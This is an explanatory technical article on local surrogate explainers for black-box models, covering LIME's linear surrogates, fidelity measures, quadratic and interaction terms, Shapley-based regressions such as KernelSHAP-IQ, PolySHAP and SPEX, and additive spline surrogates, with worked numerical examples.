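# Local surrogate explanations beyond sparse linear models: quadratic, additive, tree-based and supervised-neighbourhood methods

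## What a local surrogate is and what a linear one cannot express

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one, such as a neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees, in the region around a single input. Its purpose is to explain the complicated model's prediction for that input, often to people who act on it. The method treats the complicated model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. An analyst varies the input a little, records how the output changes, fits a readable model to the results, such as a short weighted sum or a small tree, and presents that model as the explanation of the prediction. If the black box predicts flu for a patient, the explanation might list sneezing and headache as pushing the prediction up and the absence of fatigue as pulling it down, and a doctor can check that list against what she knows.

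*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). By January 2025 more than 21,000 papers had cited LIME, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of its variants. LIME almost always fits a linear model, which gives each feature one fixed weight. A linear model cannot represent a curved effect, an effect that switches on at a threshold, or an interaction, where one feature's effect depends on the value of another. Researchers have tried replacing the linear model with quadratic regressions, sums of curves, shallow trees, and trees with linear models in their leaves. They have also tried learning which nearby points the surrogate should fit.

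### How LIME builds an explanation

Here f is the black box, x is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and g is the surrogate. LIME works in four steps.

1. It rewrites x in simplified features, such as which words a text contains, and makes several thousand altered copies of x by switching random subsets of those features off.
2. It runs the black box on every copy z and records the output f(z).
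3. It weights each copy by its closeness to x, usually with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance σ counts about 37% as much as x itself.
4. It fits g to the recorded outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted copies cost the most.

The weighted copies make up the neighbourhood. The formal objective is to choose the g in a family G that minimises

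L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is the copy z in its simplified features and Ω(g) measures how complex g is. For a tree Ω could be the depth, for a linear model the number of non-zero weights. It can also act as a hard limit: Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any linear model with more than K non-zero weights. They solve that version approximately, first picking K features with the lasso (a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero) and then fitting the weights by least squares.

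The objective does not require g to be linear. The main 2016 paper lists linear models, decision trees and falling rule lists as possible choices of G, the surrogate family, but uses only sparse linear models "for the rest of this paper". It notes that if the black box is highly non-linear even close to x, the sparse linear family may contain no faithful explanation. In a companion workshop paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) suggested fitting several families and keeping whichever matched the black box best. Neither paper tried this. The main paper left that comparison, and a study of trees with real users, to future work, on the grounds that linear explanations already worked well for several black boxes.

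The evidence for that judgement only covers which features matter. To test faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words. A surrogate could pass this test while getting the shape of every effect wrong.

Linear surrogates are still the usual choice. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes squared loss with a linear g as the common usage, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) says that LIME and most of its variants rely on linear surrogates.

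### Measuring how well a surrogate fits

Fidelity is the closeness of the surrogate's outputs to the black box's outputs in the neighbourhood. Three measures of it recur in this literature.

R² is the share of the variance in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. It equals one minus the ratio of the (weighted) sum of squared errors to the (weighted) sum of squared deviations of f from its mean. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the surrogate does no better than predicting the mean everywhere. It can be negative on points not used in the fit. An applied study of energy systems, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), computes R² on the neighbourhood samples of each explained case and averages it over the test set.

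Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the typical gap between the surrogate's predictions and the black box's, in the units of the output. Shrestha and colleagues compute it on 50,000 synthetic test points drawn from the neighbourhood.

Off-point error measures how well an explanation made at x predicts the black box at other points x′ near x. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018) proposed the measure in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, alongside a method called MAPLE. They call it the causal local explanation metric and define it as the expected loss between g(x′) and f(x′), averaged over explained points x and over neighbours x′ from a distribution around each x. In their experiments, they standardised every feature to variance one, drew five Gaussian neighbours with σ = 0.1 for each test point, and reported the root mean square error.

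Error is measured at neighbouring points x′ because an explanation can match the prediction at x and still be uninformative. The constant explanation g(x′) = f(x) has zero error at x, so a metric evaluated only at x gives it a perfect score. But its coefficients are all zero and its intercept is the whole prediction, so a reader learns nothing about what would happen if any feature changed. Its error away from x can be arbitrarily large. Plumb and colleagues wanted a metric that would not select such an explanation, and measuring error at neighbouring points rules it out whenever the black box varies there and the family contains a better explanation.

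### A worked example

Take a black box with two features,

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂² + 2x₁x₂,

and explain its prediction at the origin, where f = 0. Let the neighbours have independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and standard deviation s, all with equal weight, so that s does the job of the kernel width. The function has one straight term, one bend and one interaction.

The features are independent under the Gaussian, so the best linear surrogate's slope on each feature is that feature's covariance with f divided by the feature's variance. The slope on x₁ is s²/s² = 1. The slope on x₂ is zero because x₂ is uncorrelated with both x₂² and x₁x₂. The mean of f is s², so the surrogate is g = s² + x₁.

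The three terms of f are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add: s² from x₁, 2s⁴ from x₂² and 4s⁴ from 2x₁x₂. The surrogate reproduces only the first, which makes

R² = s² / (s² + 6s⁴) = 1 / (1 + 6s²).

Its RMSE is √6 · s². For comparison, the constant explanation g = f(0, 0) = 0 has an RMSE of √(s² + 7s⁴).

| s | R² of the linear surrogate | Variance lost with x₂² | Variance lost with 2x₁x₂ | RMSE, linear | RMSE, constant |
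|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 2% | 4% | 0.024 | 0.103 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 20% | 40% | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 29% | 57% | 2.45 | 2.83 |

At s = 1 the linear surrogate is barely better than a constant, which explains nothing. At the origin it is worse than the constant, because it predicts s² where the black box gives 0, and the constant is exact there. A metric computed only at the explained point would therefore rank the two in the wrong order.

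The surrogate gives x₂ a weight of zero, so its reader will conclude that x₂ does not matter near this point. Yet x₂ appears in both terms that the surrogate drops, and at s = 1 those terms account for six sevenths of the variance. The weight on x₁ is misleading too. Raising x₁ by one unit changes f by 1 + 2x₂, which is 3 when x₂ = 1, 0 when x₂ = −0.5, and −1 when x₂ = −1. The reported weight of 1 is the correct average over neighbours but is wrong for most of them. More samples would not fix these errors, because even the best linear model makes them.

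R² can also make a linear surrogate look better than it is. If the explained point moves to (1, 1) and s stays at 1, the bend, the interaction and the RMSE of 2.45 don't change, but f now has slopes of 3 and 4 in the two features. The straight part of the variance therefore grows from 1 to 25, and R² rises from 0.14 to 0.81. Comparisons of R² across explained points should include the RMSE.

### Shrinking the neighbourhood

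Judging by the table, making s small seems an easy fix. The straight term's variance shrinks with s² and the other two with s⁴, so the straight term dominates close enough to the origin. The same holds for any smooth function near a point where its slope is not zero.

Shrinking the neighbourhood does not improve a linear surrogate's fit at a threshold. Suppose the black box outputs 1 when x₁ > 0 and 0 otherwise, and the explained point sits on the jump. The best linear surrogate then has an R² of 2/π, about 0.64, at every neighbourhood width s, because a step looks the same at every scale. Tree ensembles are made entirely of steps, so this case is not unusual.

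Even for smooth functions the fix costs coverage. At s = 0.1 about 95% of the neighbours have an x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2, and the explanation is good for those points only. Somebody who wants to know what happens if x₂ rises to 1 would read "almost nothing" from it, while f rises by 1. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, argue that the choice of neighbourhood controls what an explanation means, and that different methods make this choice so differently that their outputs are generally not comparable. A smaller neighbourhood in effect replaces the reader's question with an easier one. (Very small neighbourhoods can fail for separate reasons as well.)

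Plumb and colleagues argue that σ = 0.25 on standardised features is too wide to be local in high dimensions, because most neighbours then spread over about a sixth of a typical feature's range. Shrestha and colleagues give LIME's default width as ¾√n for n features, which exceeds 1 when there are two or more features, and say that it cannot count as truly local.

In their measurements on real data, LIME's error mostly grows with the width. For a naive Bayes classifier on the Wine data, LIME's RMSE is 0.009 at a width of 0.1, 0.258 at 1 and 0.848 at 4. For a random forest on the Diabetes data, however, the error falls from 0.141 at width 0.3 to 0.105 at width 1 before rising to 0.419 at width 4.

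Linearity explains only part of this error. The outputs are probabilities, so a constant guess of 0.5 has an RMSE of at most 0.5, and a linear model fitted freely to the same sort of points it is tested on should do about as well as the best constant guess or better. An RMSE of 0.848 suggests that LIME was fitted to a different sort of points from those it was tested on. In the same cell of the table, the RMSE is 0.282 for LEMON, a variant that keeps the linear surrogate but samples directly from the neighbourhood instead of reweighting points from farther away. LEMON's error still grows, from 0.003 at width 0.1 to 0.224 at width 1, and that growth is a better estimate of the error due to linearity. Knab and colleagues note more generally that low fidelity can come from poor sampling, too simple a surrogate, or inadequate features.

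### When the features are only zeros and ones

The worked example let the surrogate use the raw values of x₁ and x₂, but LIME usually fits g on an interpretable representation, a list of zeros and ones that marks which pieces of the input are present. The pieces are words for text and superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) for images. A zero for a superpixel means that LIME has greyed it out.

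Squaring a binary feature adds nothing to a surrogate, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Only products of different features are new, and these can matter a good deal. In the workshop paper, Ribeiro and colleagues explain a neural network's positive verdict on the sentence "This is not bad." The linear surrogate gives positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although only the two words together produce the verdict. In an idealised version, f is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, and the four combinations have equal weight. The best linear fit is −¼ + ½z₁ + ½z₂, with an R² of ⅔. Each word gets half the effect, and the predicted score after deleting one of them is 0.25, when the true score is 0.

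LIME treats tabular data similarly. Its default implementation, described in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), cuts each feature at its quartiles and replaces the value with 1 if a sampled point falls in the same quarter as x and 0 otherwise. It draws 5,000 points, choosing a quarter uniformly at random for each feature, and fits a lightly penalised linear model, weighting each point only by how many of its features fall outside x's quarter. A point very close to x but just across a boundary therefore counts as distant, and two inputs that share a quarter on every feature get the same sampling scheme. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe LIME as sampling from a Gaussian centred on x, which does not match this default, though some other packages, such as iml, skip the binning.

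Binning lets a linear surrogate capture some curvature, as a difference in level between quarters. In the worked example with s = 1, a very wide kernel and an explained point just above zero in both features, the weight on each feature is the mean of f inside x's quarter minus the mean outside it, or about 0.43 for x₁ and −1.14 for x₂. The explanation therefore includes x₂ again, as "x₂ between 0 and 0.67 lowers the prediction". But R² drops to about 0.04, below the 0.14 that the linear model reached on raw values. Adding the product z₁z₂ leaves it at 0.04, even though the surrogate can then express any function of the two binary features. The binary representation itself limits the fit, so no tree or quadratic fitted on top of it would help. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a cruder example of the same limit, in which a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro and no pattern of present and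 absent superpixels can explain why.

The binary features also make the weights harder to trust. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a slightly simplified LIME on linear black boxes. Each weight is proportional to the feature's true slope, but the factor differs between features and depends on the kernel width and the bins. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, they obtained weights of about 11.4 and −4.1 at a kernel width of 1, and at a width of 0.53 the second weight was zero. A zero in a LIME explanation can therefore mean that the feature is irrelevant, that its effect is curved and averages out, or that the kernel width cancelled it.

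### What a richer family costs

A larger family G has two drawbacks, the first of which is that its surrogates are harder to estimate. With ten features, a linear surrogate has 11 coefficients to fit, while one with all squares and pairwise products has 66. Random sampling already makes linear explanations vary from run to run, and estimating more coefficients reliably generally takes more samples, each requiring a call to the black box. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a thousand-tree forest with 5,000 samples, but around ten minutes to explain one image classification by the Inception network.

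The second drawback is that the explanation is harder to understand. The linear explanation at the origin amounts to a single weight, while the faithful one includes a bend and a weight that changes sign with another feature. Shrestha and colleagues note that quadratic surrogates can raise fidelity but may be less interpretable. How much less probably depends on the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which 41 rules were considered overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050.

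## Adding squares and interactions to the local regression

The simplest way to enrich a linear surrogate is to keep the regression and give it more columns. Let u = z − x be the displacement of a neighbour z from the explained input x. The full quadratic surrogate in d features is

g(z) = β₀ + Σ βⱼuⱼ + Σ βⱼⱼuⱼ² + Σ βⱼₖuⱼuₖ,

where the last sum runs over all pairs j < k. An intercept, d slopes, d squares and d(d − 1)/2 products make (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients. That is 21 for five features, 66 for ten, and 496 for thirty, of which 435 belong to products. The surrogate is curved in the features but still linear in its coefficients, so weighted least squares fits it just as it fits LIME's linear model.

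### Fitting the quadratic

1. Centre and scale the features. Subtract x from each neighbour and divide by the neighbourhood width s. Scaling matters because a penalty acts on coefficients. At s = 0.1, an unscaled slope column has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a product column one of 0.01. The product then needs a coefficient ten times as large to move g equally far, and the lasso charges ten times as much for it.
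2. Choose the candidate terms. With all 496 terms for thirty features, 5,000 samples leave about ten per coefficient, and fewer that carry real weight under a narrow kernel. Restricting the quadratic to five features brings it down to 21 coefficients.
3. Fit the candidates by weighted least squares with a ridge or lasso penalty.
4. If the lasso keeps a product uⱼuₖ but drops uⱼ or uₖ, put the missing main effect back and refit.

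Picking the five features with a linear lasso, as LIME does, can discard features that matter only through squares or interactions. In the running example, f = x₁ + x₂² + 2x₁x₂ explained at the origin, the lasso would drop x₂, and with it both of the terms that the linear surrogate misses. Screening on squares as well would keep x₂ here, but it would still miss a feature that acts only through a product.

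Centring leaves the fitted function of an unpenalised regression unchanged, but it changes what the main effects mean. Suppose the explained point is (1, 1). In raw features the coefficients on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. In displacements the same function reads

f = 4 + 3u₁ + 4u₂ + u₂² + 2u₁u₂,

and the coefficients are 3 and 4. A raw main effect is the slope at the point where every feature equals zero, which for a patient's age and blood pressure is nobody. A centred main effect is the slope at the explained input, and the intercept is the surrogate's own prediction there, which the analyst can compare with the black box's. Centring also helps the penalty tell a slope from a bend. For neighbours spread around 1 with s = 0.1, x₂ and x₂² have a correlation above 0.99, while u₂ and u₂² have none.

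The rule about main effects comes from the same algebra. A surrogate that keeps u₁u₂ without u₁ forces the effect of x₁ to be zero when x₂ equals its value in the explained input. That may be true, but the regression should estimate the effect rather than fix it at zero. The restriction also depends on an arbitrary choice of origin, because (x₁ − a)(x₂ − b) contains the term −b·x₁. Moving the origin therefore brings back the slope that the analyst left out.

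### What the extra terms gain in the running example

With the explained point back at the origin, adding the product 2x₁x₂ to the linear surrogate recovers 4s⁴ of the variance, which gives

R² = (s² + 4s⁴) / (s² + 6s⁴) = (1 + 4s²) / (1 + 6s²).

| Surrogate | Coefficients | R², s = 0.1 | R², s = 0.5 | R², s = 1 | RMSE, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
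| Linear and squares | 5 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Linear and product | 4 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Full quadratic | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In this example, adding one product term improves the surrogate more than adding two squared terms. The surrogate with the product term is still off by s² at the explained point, as the linear surrogate is, because it has no squared terms to account for the bend.

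We can interpret the product by collecting the terms that contain x₁. These are x₁ + 2x₁x₂, so the effect of x₁ is 1 + 2x₂ per unit. It is useful to quote this effect at a few values of x₂ that are common in the neighbourhood. At s = 0.5, about two thirds of the neighbours have an x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, and over that range the effect of x₁ runs from 0 to 2.

The effect of x₂ is harder to describe because raising x₂ from 0 by Δ changes f by Δ² + 2x₁Δ, which depends on both x₁ and Δ. The reader also can't add the two effects together. Starting from the origin, raising either variable alone by one unit adds 1 to f, but raising both by one unit adds 4.

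The score in the last row of the table is perfect because f is itself a quadratic. Thresholds are harder to fit, and when the explained point sits on a jump in x₁, the full quadratic has exactly the same R² as the linear surrogate, about 0.64. The squared term doesn't help because it is symmetric about the jump and the step is antisymmetric, so the two are uncorrelated. Adding a cubic term would raise R² to 0.74.

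If the jump lies one s above the explained point, the quadratic raises R² from 0.44 to 0.66 by fitting a U-shape that the black box does not have. Three s below the explained point, the black box outputs 0 but the quadratic predicts 0.40, so a reader could wrongly conclude that lowering x₁ far enough raises the black box's prediction.

### Tests of quadratic and polynomial surrogates on data

*QLIME* (2020) redefines LIME's linear relationships as quadratic ones, according to its abstract, which does not mention interactions. Bramhall, Horn and colleagues tested the method on a black box that predicted whether a global staffing company's candidate placements would succeed. Mean squared error improved by 3.8% for successful placements and 2.9% for unsuccessful ones.

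These are small gains. A 3.8% fall in mean squared error is a fall of about 1.9% in the typical error. In the running example, squares alone cut the mean squared error by a third and the product alone cuts it by two thirds. Several things could explain the difference:

- The black box may have been nearly linear around most candidates.
- Staffing records probably contain many yes/no and categorical fields, where squares do not help.
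- The missing structure may have consisted of jumps or, if the surrogate had only squares, of interactions.

Gains this small also need checking on points not used in the fit. A full quadratic adds 153 terms to a linear model in 17 features. If the residuals behave like random noise, those terms still lower the error on 5,000 equally weighted fitting points by about 3%.

Bramhall and colleagues call QLIME a proof of concept, which seems right. Their experiment shows that a quadratic surrogate is workable and did somewhat better on one dataset, but not how large the gain usually is. Because the dataset is proprietary, outsiders can't rerun the comparison with another black box or find out which terms produced the improvement. Shrestha and colleagues cite QLIME for their view that quadratic surrogates can raise fidelity, but the algebra supports that view better than this experiment does.

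In a follow-up, *Towards Polynomial Adaptive Local Explanations for Healthcare Classifiers* (2022), Duell, Fan and Seisenberger keep LIME's neighbourhood but allow higher-degree polynomials, choosing the degree separately for each input. Their black box was a boosted tree ensemble that predicted whether lung cancer patients in a synthetic dataset would survive six months. For 25 patients, the surrogate's RMSE fell as the degree rose. They appear to have measured RMSE on the perturbed points used for fitting, where extra terms can hardly increase the error, and they acknowledge that the surrogate may overfit despite the ridge penalty. The example patient has 23 features, so a cubic would have 2,600 coefficients if it included all products.

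The explanations also changed with the polynomial's degree. The patient's weight was among the three most important features under the quadratic surrogate, while a cancer registration code ranked first under the cubic. Duell and colleagues rank features by the size of the surrogate's partial derivative at the explained input, and a derivative with respect to a code number is hard to interpret.

Ranking features by their derivatives also has a more general drawback, because it turns the polynomial back into a linear explanation. In the running example, the derivative with respect to x₂ is zero at the origin, so this ranking would treat x₂ as irrelevant even if the quadratic fit perfectly.

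### Interactions between image segments

When the features are binary, only products can improve the fit. An image example from Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, shows how much these products can matter. Inception v3 classifies a photograph as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. Sokol and Flach divide the photograph into 11 segments, and LIME gives its two highest weights, 0.4 and 0.3, to the adjacent segments 3 and 7.

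With every segment except number 3 covered, the black box's probability is still 77%. Uncovering number 7 as well raises it by 4 percentage points to 81%, whereas the linear surrogate predicts a rise of 30 points. (Sokol and Flach describe the two segments as "left out", which in context means left out of the covering.)

The weight of 0.3 may still be a reasonable estimate, because a linear weight averages a segment's effect over copies in which the other segment is sometimes visible and sometimes covered. Suppose for illustration that only these two segments matter and that all four combinations count equally. The published figures then imply a probability of 11% with both covered, 67% with only number 7 visible, 77% with only number 3 visible and 81% with both visible. Either segment alone raises the probability nearly as much as both together. Two separate weights cannot express this,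 but adding a product term with a coefficient of −0.52 would.

The size of the interaction depends on how the analyst covers a segment. LIME fills each covered segment with that segment's average colour, which can leave the outlines of the dog visible. When Sokol and Flach used solid black instead, segment 3 alone no longer produced the Eskimo dog prediction, and the network's top two classes were Siberian husky at 59% and chihuahua at 17%. Part of the apparent redundancy between the segments may therefore come from the average-colour filling.

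### Weighted regression over feature subsets

A separate line of work fits such products systematically, starting from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are features, and the payoff ν(S) is the black box's output when only the features in S keep their values, minus its output when none do. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in ν when that feature is added, over all possible orders of adding the features. The Shapley values of all features sum to ν for the full set.

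KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, computes these values with a regression like LIME's. It samples subsets of the m features and fits a linear model to ν, weighting each subset of size a by (m − 1) / (C(m, a) · a · (m − a)), where C(m, a) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one or nine features gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Nearly empty copies of the input therefore get as much weight as nearly complete ones, so this neighbourhood is not local in LIME's sense.

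Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, replaced the linear model with one that includes interactions. They start from the Choquet integral, a way of aggregating features that assigns a value to every subset of them. On binary features it can reproduce any ν, at the price of 2ᵐ parameters. A k-additive version sets all interactions among more than k features to zero. For k = 2 and ten features, 55 parameters remain out of 1,024. (This is the full quadratic's 66 without the ten redundant squares and the intercept.)

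The regression returns a score for each feature and an interaction index for each pair of features. A positive index means that two features contribute more together than separately, and a negative index means that they are redundant, as in the photograph of the dog. Pelegrina and colleagues tested the method on neural networks and random forests for two datasets, of 442 diabetes patients and 1,599 red wines. They report that it needed fewer evaluations of the black box to approximate the Shapley values.

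Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, made the interactions themselves the target. For features i and j and a set T of other features, the joint effect is

ν(T with i and j) − ν(T with i) − ν(T with j) + ν(T).

The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over all T. KernelSHAP-IQ estimates it in stages. It fits single-feature scores, computes the residuals, fits pairs to those residuals with different weights, and continues to triples if the user wants them. Finally, it adjusts the scores so that they add up to the prediction. For pairs, it subtracts half of each interaction from the score of each feature involved.

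In the idealised "not bad" example, the black box outputs 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are ½ for each word, and the interaction is 1. After the adjustment, each word scores 0 and the pair scores 1, which matches how the black box works.

The published examples show similar effects. In a film review, "never" and "forget" together raise the predicted sentiment, while "forget" alone lowers it. In a model of Californian house prices, the Shapley values for a property in San Francisco assign contributions to both its latitude and its longitude. When the explanation also includes pairs of features, latitude's own contribution vanishes and most of it moves to the pair of latitude and longitude, which together give the location.

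Fumagalli and colleagues judged accuracy by comparing the estimates with exact interaction indices, which they computed by brute force for real models with 8 to 16 features. KernelSHAP-IQ clearly beat three sampling methods on house prices and bike rentals, and tied with one of them for best on pairs of words. These comparisons measure how well the method estimates the indices, not fidelity, since even exact pairwise indices can describe a black box poorly if it relies on interactions among three or more features. KernelSHAP-IQ has also been proven to converge only for single features and pairs, and errors made at one stage carry over into the next.

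### Interactions as a means to better single-feature scores

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) uses the same kind of regression for a different purpose. It fits interactions to estimate single-feature Shapley values more accurately, then removes the interactions from the result. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Choose which interactions to include, such as all pairs, or all pairs and half of the triples.
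2. Sample more subsets than there are coefficients, and evaluate the black box on each.
3. Fit the polynomial by weighted least squares, with the constraint that the coefficients sum to ν for the full set.
4. Divide each interaction equally among its members and add the shares to their own coefficients.

On the "not bad" example, PolySHAP finds a coefficient of 1 for the pair and 0 for each word, then splits the 1 equally between the two words. The resulting scores of ½ and ½ are the same as a linear surrogate gives. They are accurate as Shapley values, but they don't show that the words act together. An analyst who wants to show the interaction has to report the coefficients from before the split.

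Fumagalli, Witter and Musco tested PolySHAP on 15 explanation tasks with 8 to 101 features, using 30 inputs for each task and up to 20,000 evaluations per input. They compared the estimates with exact Shapley values. With ordinary sampling, adding terms for pairs of features reduced the error, and adding terms for triples reduced it further when there were enough evaluations to include them.

Much of that advantage disappears under paired sampling, a common technique that evaluates every sampled subset together with its complement. They prove that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same scores as second-order PolySHAP, without fitting a single product. A short calculation makes this plausible. Let zᵢ be 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The difference between a product on a subset and the same product on the complement is

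zᵢzⱼ − (1 − zᵢ)(1 − zⱼ) = zᵢ + zⱼ − 1.

This is linear, and it splits the interaction equally between the two features, as PolySHAP's last step does.

With paired sampling, adding pairwise terms therefore does not improve single-feature scores, and KernelSHAP, which omits them, needs far fewer samples to get started. Adding triples does improve accuracy, and third-order PolySHAP was the most accurate method on five tabular tasks with 8 to 30 features. The improvement was modest with 60 features or more because the budget allowed only a small share of the triples, since 101 features have 166,650 of them. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco also prove that estimates from the k-additive Choquet model converge to the exact Shapley values for every k. Pelegrina and colleagues could not guarantee exact values even with every subset evaluated.

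### Searching for a few interactions among hundreds of words

Listing all interactions becomes impossible for long texts, since a hundred words have about 75 million combinations of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a small number of combinations matter and searches for those directly, in inputs of up to about 1,000 features. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-feature methods attribute the positive classification to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX attributes it to the pair.

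SPEX writes the black box's output as a weighted sum of parity terms. Each term corresponds to a group of words and equals +1 if an even number of those words is present and −1 if an odd number is. Kang and colleagues design the masks so that the model's outputs can be combined into sums of the terms' coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them. Shifting the masks then flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern that identifies its group, and an algorithm for decoding error-correcting codes recovers the group from the pattern. On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the outputs of language models up to 20% more faithfully than single-feature methods.

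SPEX needs tens of thousands of calls to the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number about tenfold. It masks random subsets of the input, fits gradient-boosted trees to the model's outputs, converts the trees into parity terms, and keeps the largest terms. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than a lasso on single features. The lasso stopped improving as the number of samples grew, which suggests that it had reached the limit of what a linear surrogate can express. SPEX was competitive with the lasso only at the larger sample sizes. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco report that ProxySPEX estimates Shapley values better than KernelSHAP only when there are fewer than about five samples per feature.

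Both teams measure fidelity as R² on uniformly random masks, which hide about half of the input. A typical test hides about 150 words of a 300-word review, so a high R² is little evidence of how closely the surrogate matches the model when someone changes two or three words.

ProxySPEX works because large interactions tend to come with large lower-order terms. Butler and colleagues took the largest terms for 20 inputs from each of two tasks. For each term they checked how many of the groups formed by removing one member were also on the list, and the average share was above 80%. This seems to support the rule of keeping main effects alongside their interactions, but the parity terms produce some of the pattern by themselves. Written in parity terms, the "not bad" function is

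¼ − ¼p₁ − ¼p₂ + ¼p₁p₂, with p = −1 for a word that is present and +1 for one that is absent.

All four coefficients have the same size, although the black box responds only to the pair. The same function has a single term when written with ordinary products. A parity coefficient therefore does not measure the extra effect of having both words, and an analyst who wants to show that effect should first convert the parity terms to ordinary products.

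Even a sparse surrogate of this kind is long. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 coefficients to match the fidelity of the full set of terms on sentiment analysis and image captioning. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, Kang and colleagues report that SPEX's interactions align with the sentences that people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that those annotations don't show how the facts combine. The agreement is therefore evidence that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but not that people can make sense of the interactions between them.

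## Giving each feature its own curve: local additive models and splines

A quadratic regression can bend a feature's effect in only one way. A local additive surrogate leaves the shape open by giving each feature its own curve and adding the curves together:

g(x) = b + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_d(x_d).

Statisticians call this form a generalized additive model, or GAM. If every curve is a straight line, the model reduces to the linear surrogate. The curves may flatten out, turn or jump, but the effect of one feature cannot depend on the value of another. Curves only help with numerical features, since a straight line already fits both values of a binary feature.

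The formula alone doesn't determine the height of each curve, because adding 5 to h₁ and subtracting 5 from h₂ leaves every prediction unchanged. The usual remedy is to make each curve average zero over the neighbourhood, so that b is the average prediction. For explaining a single input, setting every curve to zero at that input is often more useful, as centring did for the quadratic. Each curve then shows how the prediction changes when only that feature changes.

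### Fitting the curves

Splines are the classical choice. The analyst writes each curve as a weighted sum of, say, eight smooth bumps spread over the feature's range. That makes 81 coefficients for ten features and 241 for thirty, against 66 and 496 for the full quadratic. She then minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Σ λⱼ ∫ hⱼ″(t)² dt,

where the second sum penalises each curve for bending. A very large λⱼ forces hⱼ into a straight line, while a λⱼ of zero lets it wiggle freely. To choose λⱼ, she can draw fresh neighbours, query the black box on them, and keep the value with the lowest error.

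Smoothing matters even though most black boxes are deterministic. An interaction that no curve can express appears as scatter around the curves, and with few neighbours an unpenalised curve will fit that scatter. Each curve is least reliable at its ends, because only about 5% of Gaussian neighbours lie more than two standard deviations from the centre in a given feature.

Boosting builds each curve by adding small corrections, each fitted to the remaining errors. Konstantinov and Utkin (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning with an Ensemble of Gradient Boosting Machines*, train one boosted ensemble per feature. They use the lasso in each round to weight the features, so each curve comes with an explicit weight. The number of rounds and the size of the corrections control how rough the curves become. Stepped curves suit black boxes that are themselves made of trees.

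A third option is the neural additive model (NAM), which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2020. It feeds each feature into its own small neural network, adds up the outputs, and trains all the networks together. The smoothness of the curves depends on weight penalties and on when training stops, which are harder to set than a single λ.

### What the curves recover in the running example

For f = x₁ + x₂² + 2x₁x₂ at the origin, the best additive surrogate has h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂² − s² and b = s². It recovers the straight term and the bend but misses the interaction, so

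R² = (1 + 2s²) / (1 + 6s²),

or 0.60 at s = 0.5. This matches the linear surrogate with squares, since the only bend in this function is a square. Free curves do better at thresholds. If the black box jumps from 0 to 1 at x₁ = 0, a stepped curve can reproduce it exactly, where the linear and quadratic surrogates both stopped at 0.64. A smoothing spline would round the jump off.

This surrogate's plots are a straight line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂. Both are correct when only one feature changes from the origin. But adding the two curves gives a rise in f of 2 when both features go to 1, which is half the true rise.

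The plots don't show the missing interaction, and would look the same if it were −2x₁x₂ or if there were none. Printing R² beside them would give some warning. The analyst can also draw each neighbour as a dot, offset vertically from the curve by its residual. In the plot for x₁, the dots would fan out on both sides of the origin, with a standard deviation of 2s|x₁|. A fan like this suggests that the feature's effect depends on another feature.

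### When one curve stands in for another

If two features are nearly copies of each other, the analyst can add almost any bend to one curve and subtract it from the other without changing the predictions. Statisticians call this concurvity. The penalty then determines each feature's share of the effect, and a different penalty may give different shares.

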